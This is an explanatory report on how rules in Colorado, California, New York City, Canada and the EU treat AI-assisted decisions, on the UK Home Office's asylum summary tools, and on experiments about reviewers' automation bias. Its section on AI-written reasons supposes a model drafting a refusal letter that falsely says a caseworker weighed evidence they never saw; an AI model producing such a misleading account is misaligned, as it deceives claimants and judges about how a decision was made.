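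The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules at Colorado's public hearing in October. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms that the office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, so employers may have only days to study them.

The largest gap is in the act itself, which excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A related exclusion does not apply if the system produces a score, ranking or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. The August draft defined an inference as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A summary that reads "solid experience, some unexplained gaps" contains at least one inference under that definition, so the employer may not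 be able to treat the tool as only a summariser. A neutral summary that leaves out a qualification does not contain an inference.

### California and New York City

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which Zweifel-Keegan explains means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". The test is therefore whether a person was involved, not how much the AI contributed. A person is involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

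California's test is much closer to Article 22 than to Colorado's, because once a reviewer meets the three conditions, it doesn't matter how strongly the output influenced them. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, cited California's threshold when it asked Colorado to tighten its own.

The Californian rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A covered business must tell people about the technology in advance and, on request, explain how it used the output. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer need not offer either the opt-out or the appeal if the tool only assesses whether applicants can do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.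 Leila could therefore learn how the model had assessed her but have no right under these rules to appeal to a person.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software whose score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The city's implementing rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. In those cases, the employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

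Comparing the AI output with each of the other criteria separately gives strange results. The law applies if an employer gives an AI score 30% of the weight and four other criteria 17.5% each, but not if the score has 40% and an interview has 60%. Weight also doesn't reliably measure influence. In the second example, if all the finalists interview about equally well, the AI score will decide who gets the job.

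Employers also decide for themselves whether their tool meets the definition. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that considers its tool outside the definition has no audit to publish.

### Canada's low threshold

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the lowest threshold of these rules. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions by federal institutions. These institutions have had to comply since April 2020, and the government last revised the directive in June 2025. It does not bind private employers or banks.

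An institution must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how seriously it could affect people. The duties to explain decisions and obtain outside review increase with the level. The system may make the decision alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

How much a tool influences a decision therefore matters very little in Canada. The directive covers a tool that only slightly assists an official, but the duties are light if the possible harm is small. This avoids most arguments about whether an output was "substantial" or "principal". However, officials have to assess many tools that hardly matter, and keeping the AI's role small in a high-impact decision does little to reduce their duties.

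### The EU AI Act's exemption

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, assessing creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum claims. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14). An employer that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used.

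The act also fills part of the gap left by Article 22. Under Article 86, someone can ask an organisation to explain a decision that significantly and adversely affected them if it was taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 does not use the word "solely". The explanation has to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The phrase resembles Colorado's, but the exemption is narrower than it first appears. The system must be intended for one of four purposes:

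- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting departures from earlier decision-making patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating documents

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The recruiter's colour marks are a form of profiling, so the exemption does not apply, no matter how little the marks influence anyone.

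The act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which normally depends on the provider's instructions and marketing, while the other rules depend more on how an organisation uses the output. Under the act, the provider of a document-summarising tool can therefore assess it, record that it is exempt and register it before any recruiter uses it. But an employer cannot always rely on that assessment. If an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rate applicants, it may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose, in which case it takes on the provider's much heavier duties.

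None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a part of the Digital Omnibus separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, European applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

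### The recruiter under each rule

The table applies each rule to the recruiter with 200 applications, assuming the rule binds the employer. For the US and Canadian federal rules, that means the employer is a government agency. The last column describes the process in a way that might help the employer avoid the rule.

| Rule | Does it cover the colour marks? | Main consequence | Description that might avoid it |
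|---|---|---|---|
| US principal-basis test | Yes, because the marks supply the justification for many rejections | Testing, impact assessment, human review and possible appeal | "An official independently reviews every application" |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Probably, because the marks classify applicants and most outcomes match them | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | "The tool only summarises" |
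| California, from January 2027 | Probably for the 160 files the recruiter skimmed, but not for the 40 they read | Notice and access to information, perhaps no appeal | "A trained recruiter analyses every file" |
| New York City | Yes, if the mark outweighs every other criterion | Annual bias audit and notice | "Experience counts for more than the mark" |
| Canada | Yes, because the tool assists the recruiter | Impact assessment, with further duties by level | "The tool plays no part in assessing applicants" |
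| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, because the tool evaluates and profiles applicants | Duties for provider and employer, right to an explanation | "The tool only prepares the files" |

Some of these descriptions would require the employer to change how it works. If a trained recruiter really analysed every file, Leila would probably get her interview, and it would matter less that the Californian rules no longer applied.

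New York's is the easiest to adopt without changing anything. The employer can write a policy that gives experience 50% of the weight and the colour 30%, but the recruiter does not calculate a total, so nobody can tell from the policy how much the colour influenced the recruiter. The only good evidence would come from hiding the colours for some vacancies, which the city does not require.

Employers can also say that sorting happens before the decision. SIFMA (2026), which represents the US securities industry, asked Colorado to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. This is reasonable if a person then examines each case afresh. But the recruiter's employer could describe its process in the same words, since the model sorts out 160 applications and a human reviews them, though only at a glance.

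A different company could also run the AI. For example, a staffing agency could rank the 200 applicants and send the employer 20 names without scores. The employer could then truthfully say that it had not used AI. The Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on who should be responsible in such cases, because the act does not expressly address organisations that rely on technology someone else operates.

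An employer might also replace the marks with fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone with less than three years' experience. M-25-21 does not count software as AI if its behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules", and Crenshaw wants Colorado to exclude simple cut-offs too. These exclusions make sense for a rule that a manager devised and can defend. But if a language model suggested the three-year rule and the manager accepted it without much thought, the AI would have influenced every rejection without assessing any applicant. OPM requires agencies to validate criteria that AI has drafted, but a private employer in Colorado could more easily overlook the AI's influence.

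The simplest change would be to remove the colours and keep the summaries. The employer could then claim Colorado's exclusion for summarising tools and, with more difficulty, the EU exemption for preparatory tasks. The recruiter would no longer see a red mark on Leila's application, but the summary would still omit the qualification on page three.

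## Can an AI-written summary decide a case?

Without the colours, the model no longer scores Leila or recommends anything, but a recruiter who relies on its incomplete summary will probably still reject her. With a complete summary she would probably get an interview, so the summary is a critical input even though it contains no opinion about her.

Summarising is one of the most common uses of generative AI in casework, and both Colorado and OPM treat it more leniently than scoring.

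### How a summary can settle an outcome

Summaries matter a great deal in asylum claims, where much of the evidence is often the claimant's own account. A UK caseworker must decide whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, for which they fear persecution, and then whether they would face a reasonable likelihood of persecution if they returned. Someone else may have conducted the interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more.

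Suppose a claimant named Samira told her interviewer that the police had detained her twice after protests. She gave the wrong year for the first detention and corrected it two questions later. On page 38 of the transcript, she mentioned that officers had recently gone to her mother's house and asked where Samira was. A language model summarises the transcript for a caseworker who has never met Samira.

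The model could write a summary in which every sentence is true but omit the visit to Samira's mother, which is the only evidence that the police are still looking for Samira. Without it, the caseworker may believe everything Samira said about the past and still see no reasonable likelihood of persecution in future.

The model could also include every fact but change the emphasis. If the summary opens with "inconsistent dates" and mentions the correction near the end, the caseworker begins with a doubt about Samira's honesty and may read the rest less generously.

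The model could invent a detail. Perhaps Samira said that her sister had gone back for a wedding, and the model writes that Samira went. A caseworker could then reasonably wonder why someone afraid of the police would have made the trip.

Finally, the model could frame the case around a question that has an obvious answer. If it introduces the facts with "The main issue is why she stayed for eight months after her first detention", the caseworker may be inclined to refuse the claim unless she had a good explanation. If it introduces the same facts with "The main issue is whether the police are still looking for her", the caseworker may turn to page 38 instead.

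In March 2026, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion in which the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson review research on why models make such mistakes. Language models can neglect material in the middle of a long text, and they handle ambiguity and implied meaning poorly. They are also less accurate about cultures that English-language texts rarely describe. A 50-page transcript in which someone speaks indirectly about torture, through an interpreter, on page 25 presents all of these difficulties.

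### Why a careful reader can miss an omission

A caseworker who doubts the summary's statement about the wedding trip can check it against the transcript, but when the summary omits something, there is no statement to check.

A second claimant's transcript could match Samira's except that no officers visited her mother. The model could write identical summaries for both women. Even an experienced, sceptical caseworker cannot tell from the summary alone which woman it describes. Extra time and training help only if they lead the caseworker to read the transcript.

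A fluent summary usually reads as though nothing is missing, although some omissions are obvious, such as when it mentions a second detention but not a first. Checking for omissions also takes much longer than checking for inventions. A caseworker might verify 20 sentences in ten minutes if each one had a page reference, but to rule out an omission, they have to read the whole transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to reduce.

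### The Home Office's pilots

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two generative AI tools in asylum cases, neither of which recommends an outcome. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in claimants' countries.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots that ran between May and December 2024:

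| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the tool / without it | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Quality of the output | Specialists removed 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete | Users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of queries |
| Staff confidence | 23% of respondents not fully confident | 5% not confident |
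| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23% figure for ACS represents six of the 26 people who answered a survey. The 9% figure is more informative because specialists reviewed every summary. However, they removed the faulty ones before any caseworker saw them, so the pilot did not show what caseworkers do when they receive a bad summary.

The Home Office also did not report how caseworkers saved the time. It described the 23 minutes as a 32% saving, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, so on average caseworkers still spent a good deal of time on the transcript. They may have read it once in full and used the summary instead of a second reading, which would be fairly harmless, or they may have skimmed it the first time. Staff also recorded the data themselves.

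The department concluded that ACS had not affected the quality of decisions. Its quality reviewers had upheld similar proportions of sampled decisions made with and without the tool, and none of the 11 caseworkers it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced them. The interviews are weak evidence, because caseworkers could not tell whether a fact they never saw, because the summary left it out, would have changed their decision.

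The comparison of outcomes was also too small to show much. The Home Office found no significant difference for the most common nationality. But if about half of all claims succeed, a comparison of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in the success rate, and a single nationality provides even fewer cases. Even identical success rates would not prove that the summaries were harmless, because ten wrong refusals and ten wrong grants would leave the average unchanged.

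### The legal opinion and the government's answer

The barristers' main argument in the Open Rights Group opinion is that the Home Office cannot easily save time and still carry out a full review. The law requires an asylum decision-maker to "take everything material into account", as a Court of Appeal judge put it in 2000. If caseworkers check each summary against the whole transcript, it is hard to see how they save time. The barristers therefore suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent. They had no direct evidence of this, and some of the time saved could come from caseworkers using the summaries to refresh their memory.

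Their firmest conclusion is that fairness entitles claimants to know that AI is involved, how the Home Office uses it and what the summary contains, and that failing to tell them is likely to be unlawful. Most of their other conclusions depend on what caseworkers do. If a caseworker relies on a summary that omits relevant evidence, instead of on the transcript, there is a significant risk that the decision is unlawful because the caseworker did not consider that evidence. An invented detail in the summary could also make the decision unlawful, as a material error of fact.

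The barristers also argue that the Home Office has a heightened *Tameside* duty to find out how accurate the tools are, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture. This is legal advice to a campaigning organisation, not a ruling. It is less convincing about APS, because the barristers assumed that the tool gave no references to its sources, but users in the pilot reported that it did.

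The government says that people make the decisions. On 28 April 2026, the day after ACS came into use, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim and had to read all the evidence first. In the same answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), he said that quality checks cover whether staff considered every document submitted with a claim.

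If every caseworker follows that rule, an omission in the summary should do limited harm, since they will reach page 38 anyway. But Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, point out that the Home Office does not require staff to check the AI's output against the original. A caseworker can read the transcript quickly, with the summary in mind, and never notice that the two differ. Norris said AI would provide information that "further informs outcomes", according to Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month*. That is hard to reconcile with the pilot interviewees' view that the summaries could not influence a decision.

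Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has also confirmed it did not follow the principles of the government's AI Playbook, which include meaningful human control. The Playbook was published after the pilots but before either tool was fully rolled out.

### What later checks found

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 of the summaries ACS had produced since its roll-out. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first assessment. The specialists examined 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them, about 15% of the 203. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, though the specialists may not have applied the same standard as the pilot.

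In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October, Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked only about 0.3% of summaries. A sample of 203 is reasonable for estimating the failure rate. If the sample was random, the 22% figure has a margin of error of about six points. The more serious problem is that checking a sample doesn't protect claimants whose summaries weren't checked. During the pilot, specialists removed every summary they found faulty before a caseworker could read it. Now most faulty summaries presumably reach the caseworker.

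The specialists' marking form is not well suited to finding omissions. According to a freedom of information response described by Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, they score each summary on five criteria, including whether it has the most important facts, but a summary can fail only on factual consistency or usefulness for getting to know the case. A specialist might still fail a very incomplete summary as not useful. But a summary of Samira's interview that left out only the visit to her mother could pass easily, because it would be consistent and would introduce her case well.

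Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of summaries are unfit for use, that is 150 in every 1,000, so caseworkers either don't notice most of them or don't report them.

The claimant would be much more likely to notice. Samira can correct the record of her interview but cannot see the summary. According to Illingworth, the minister Anna Turley wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. Outsiders also have little information. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 8 June, allowed the department to withhold further information about the pilot evaluation.

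EIN also reports that Open Rights Group found the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. This casts some doubt on the promised efficiency, but changes in staffing or the mix of claims could also explain the fall. In October the Home Office said it regularly monitored the tools and had committed to publishing new evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The independent borders inspector, who had earlier found that one tool's reliability "varied", was considering what to inspect next year.

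### Do models summarise everyone in the same way?

A summary can also put someone at a disadvantage if the model would have described another person with the same history differently. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this at the London School of Economics with social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs. He used a language model to copy each description with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same reduced mobility and one-bedroom flat. After he discarded pairs that did not match closely, 617 pairs remained.

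Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and the other two were older models included for comparison. Rickman found no significant gender differences on any measure in Llama 3's summaries. Gemma's summaries mentioned physical and mental health problems more often for men, described men's conditions more directly and tended to play down women's needs. They were also more negative about men, but councils allocate care according to need, so a bleak description can help someone get it.

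The study did not test whether social workers would have offered the women less care. The original texts were only 200 to 500 words, and a model that condenses a 50-page interview has to leave out far more. Rickman also excluded records that mentioned domestic violence, because the situation would not be comparable if the gender were changed. This limits the method's use for asylum claims, some of which are made mainly because of such violence.

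Newer models still respond to gender in related tasks. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested how five models from different companies rated the urgency of emergency patients, using 374,275 evaluations. With every model, changing the patient's gender changed the rating in more than 5% of cases, more than random variation could explain. For Gemini 3 Flash, changing both the name and the gender altered 11.7% of ratings, while changing either one alone altered about 19%. Because the study tested ratings rather than summaries, it does not show that these models leave out women's symptoms, but it does suggest that an organisation should test the particular model it uses, and test again when it changes models.

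A review of medical language models, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found gender bias in 15 of 16 studies. That proportion probably overstates how common such bias is, because researchers who find none may be less likely to publish, and many of the models were old. In recommendation letters, for example, GPT-3.5 used more words associated with assertiveness and achievement for men than for women.

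### The case for summaries

People who read whole files also miss things. Electronic care records can span decades, and Rickman notes that avoidable harm has occurred because staff did not know about important details in them. He also cites research in which language models summarised health records better than people did. A caseworker reading the fifth long transcript of the week may overlook the visit to Samira's mother, and a good summary could draw attention to it.

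The tool should therefore be compared with how people actually read, not with a perfect reader. The Home Office has not published how often caseworkers without ACS miss an important fact. If they do so in 20% of cases, a tool that omits an important fact in 9% could improve decisions, especially if staff also read the transcript, but if they do so in only 2%, the tool could make decisions worse.

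References to the source would make summaries safer. The designers of ACS left them out of the pilot version to reduce technical complexity, and some caseworkers told the Home Office that this limited the time they saved. With a link after each sentence, a caseworker could discover within seconds that it was Samira's sister who went to the wedding, but the links would not help them find information the model had left out.

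The Open Rights Group legal opinion suggests an index instead, which might list the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. The caseworker would then read the claimant's own words, so the model would have less opportunity to change the emphasis or invent a detail. An index can still miss a paragraph. The most direct protection against omissions is to show the summary to the claimant or their lawyer before the decision. Samira would probably notice at once that the visit was missing. This would add a step and some translation costs to a system meant to be faster, but a missing fact can lead to an appeal, which takes much longer.

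Newer models may reduce the need for some of these checks. According to Open Rights Group, both Home Office tools use GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But when Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, he found that the errors had gone and the omissions remained. That was an informal test on a different task. If it reflects a wider trend, spot checks for false statements will find fewer problems while summaries still omit important facts.

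### When the model writes the reasons

Organisations also use generative AI at the end of a case, to write the reasons for the outcome. For example, immigration judges have been trained on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that can outline cases and draft rulings, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*.

If a caseworker decides first, records the main reasons and asks the model to turn them into a clear letter, the model has little influence on the outcome. But the caseworker loses a useful check, because people who have to write out their reasons sometimes discover that they don't have good ones. A model can turn a weak note into three confident paragraphs, so the caseworker may never notice the weakness.

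The letter can also misrepresent how the caseworker decided. Suppose the caseworker reads only the summary, refuses Samira's claim, and asks a model to draft the letter from the full transcript. The model finds the visit on page 38 and writes that the caseworker considered it but gave it little weight, when in fact the caseworker had never heard of it. If the caseworker signs the letter without checking it, Samira and any judge who hears her appeal will believe that somebody weighed her best evidence. If the model had worked only from the caseworker's notes, the letter would not have mentioned the visit, and Samira would have learned what had gone wrong.

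A draft written before the decision influences it more directly. A caseworker who opens a file and finds a finished refusal letter has in effect received a recommendation to refuse. The caseworker can agree by signing it, but to disagree must find the flaw in a well-written argument and write a different letter. Asking the model for two drafts, one granting the claim and one refusing it, would make the effort of either choice more equal, but both drafts could omit the same fact.

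AI can also check reasons that a person has written. According to Eastern Eye, Copilot can comment on how fully a judge's draft deals with the evidence and submissions, and point out omissions. A caseworker could likewise write a few lines of reasons, then ask a model what in the transcript those reasons fail to address. The model might again miss the visit to Samira's mother, but the caseworker would already have had to form their own view of the case.

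## Do reviewers correct AI recommendations in experiments?

When an asylum caseworker relies on a faulty summary, often nobody finds out, because there is no list of right answers to check the decisions against. Experimenters can make such a list by deciding in advance which recommendations will be wrong. They then show these to people as the work of an AI and count how many people notice the errors.

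Results vary widely across recent experiments. People screening job applicants copied a biased system's recommendations almost exactly, while recruitment and banking professionals largely ignored recommendations that would have earned them more money.

### Too much trust and too little

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation, including a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues that used simulated flight tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in such settings found that people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. Psychologists call these errors of omission and errors of commission. A caseworker makes an error of omission by missing the visit to Samira's mother because the summary leaves it out, and an error of commission by refusing her claim over a wedding trip that the model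 invented.

In 2019, Green and Chen studied whether reviewers correct risk scores. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites their later work among studies showing that an algorithm's output can change how people weigh evidence, confidence and responsibility.

People also reject good advice from algorithms, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output of a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). A 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues offers one explanation. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as showing that people turn against an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans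 overall.

### Choosing between equal applicants

The experiment most similar to the recruiter's 200 applications is in *No Thoughts Just AI*, from the University of Washington. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people, recruited online in the United States, to choose candidates to interview for four jobs. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Names and club memberships suggested that two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four were equally qualified and the fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

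Participants had no AI recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

Without AI, participants filling well-paid jobs chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. On the influence measure described earlier, that is a shift of about 40 percentage points in either direction. In the moderate-bias condition, which was based on rates the researchers had measured in three real language models, the AI favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

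None of these choices was wrong in itself. When two candidates are equally good, following an AI recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie, and a participant who did so could have defended each choice of whom to interview. The discrimination appears only when someone counts the choices across many vacancies, so a reviewer who checks one file at a time will struggle to notice it, however careful they are. Priya's green mark probably broke a tie like this, getting her an interview ahead of similar applicants.

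The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would turn down a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. In about 15% of trials, participants chose the unsuitable fifth candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded these trials because the choice suggested inattention, but an employer cannot exclude decisions made by inattentive recruiters.

A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias shifted choices by only about 4 points when it matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49 when it went against them. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson attributes this to people accepting the AI's biases unless they were obvious. An AI that recommends only white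 men for management jobs looks suspicious to many Americans, but one with an unfamiliar preference may not.

Few participants were professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. However, participants who had hired people before were about as likely to follow the AI as those who had not.

### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

Other researchers have tested advice that is definitely right or wrong. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food benefits but do not decide the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and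 the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

The researchers measured the effect of incorrect suggestions on the 35 questions where at least some participants had seen one. Most were hard, and caseworkers without help got only 38% right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it to 18.5%. On the few easy questions, where 75% of unaided answers were right, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

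When the chatbot's suggestion was incorrect, about 81 of every 100 answers were wrong, but 62 would have been wrong without any suggestion. The incorrect suggestions therefore caused only roughly 20 of the errors. They did the most damage on easy questions, where caseworkers needed advice least, causing about 50 errors in every 100 answers.

The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored only 76%, although they could have scored at least 96% by accepting everything. The caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was, and their estimates had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

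A reviewer who cannot tell good AI advice from bad will show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones. Telling such a reviewer to trust the AI less would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second.

The chatbots still raised caseworkers' scores by 21 points on average, and even the least accurate group (53% to 73% accurate) raised them by 8. The accuracy of real models is probably somewhere in the middle of the range that the researchers tested. The best model on the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which uses different questions about the same benefit, answered about 77% correctly.

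The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so the experiment may overstate how often a caseworker with a policy manual would be misled. But the clients were imaginary and the caseworkers had no queue of people waiting.

### Professionals who ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much weaker reliance on AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. They first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained a conventional prediction model, not a language model, on the results.

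Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. One group had no AI. A second used a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A third had a "fair" model that used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

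Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the model every time. The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one.

Even this weak influence changed who was successful. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own summary, said that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), stressed that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination. Both descriptions of the experiment are fair, because people can reject most of a system's advice and still pass on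 some of its bias.

Some of the distrust may have been sensible. The model used facts such as age, income and an interview score to predict how well a stranger would add up numbers. Professionals in follow-up interviews doubted that an AI could rate interviews at all. They may have been rejecting an odd prediction rather than AI in general.

Training may help people judge when to trust advice. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target. After answering, the cadets received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 people from nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education, had done the same task. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely than the comparison group's did. West Point teaches its students about AI, which may explain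 the difference. However, fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the study, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

### Do people accept advice that suits their prejudices?

A reviewer might also follow AI advice when it confirms a stereotype and override it when it does not. An overall agreement rate would not show this. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study of public-sector decisions, in which people relied more on advice that supported what they already believed.

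They conclude that the professionals in their own experiment also overrode the fair model to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, but their figures support a more modest claim. Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans tended to choose them, to the same extent with the fair model, the generic model or no AI. The fair model therefore failed to remove these preferences, but neither model strengthened them.

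In the Washington experiment, by contrast, participants who considered the AI unimportant resisted it most when it agreed with a stereotype. Perhaps people accept stereotyped advice when they share the stereotype or do not notice it, and resist it when they recognise the kind of bias they have heard about, though none of these experiments can confirm this.

Human judgement can also make a biased system fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters' lists of candidates were more balanced by gender than lists from AI alone, and that more deliberation led to fairer results.

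### Why the results differ

Whether reviewers catch an error seems to depend heavily on how it looks. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people online to check emissions figures, which an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, against the original table. They caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the rules for what counted, although the rules were on the screen. They also tended to reject a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, with only 21% accepting it.

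The same pattern probably holds in casework. A recruiter would notice a degree dated 2062 in a summary but might easily accept "two years of supervisory experience" when the applicant had only covered for a manager during holidays.

Whether reviewers form a judgement before they see the AI's advice may also explain some of the differences. The professionals in Gaudeul's study had to state what kind of applicant they preferred before they began, and they were fairly resistant to the AI. The résumé screeners and the Los Angeles caseworkers saw the recommendation and the case together, and they followed the recommendation more. The groups and their tasks differed, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

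General experience does not necessarily help reviewers recognise when a particular AI output is wrong. Years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores. A caseworker who has spent four years on housing problems may know no more than a newcomer about deducting medical travel. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites a finding that even experienced recruiters who say they are sceptical of AI may accept its inconsistent recommendations.

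Attitude toward AI had a clearer effect. In the emissions task, people who disliked AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a chatbot experiment, where people who trusted the chatbot did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

Workload generally makes automation bias worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) lists complex tasks and time pressure among the causes of this bias, and the résumé screeners had less than a minute for each file. Small amounts of extra work can matter too. People rejected fewer figures when Beck and colleagues required them to type in the right figure for each one they rejected. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

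It is less clear that higher stakes make people more careful, and no experiment can ethically reproduce the stakes of an asylum claim. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect in the emissions task, but it was only 75 pence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that accountability to other people reduces automation bias, and such accountability may matter more to an official than a small payment.

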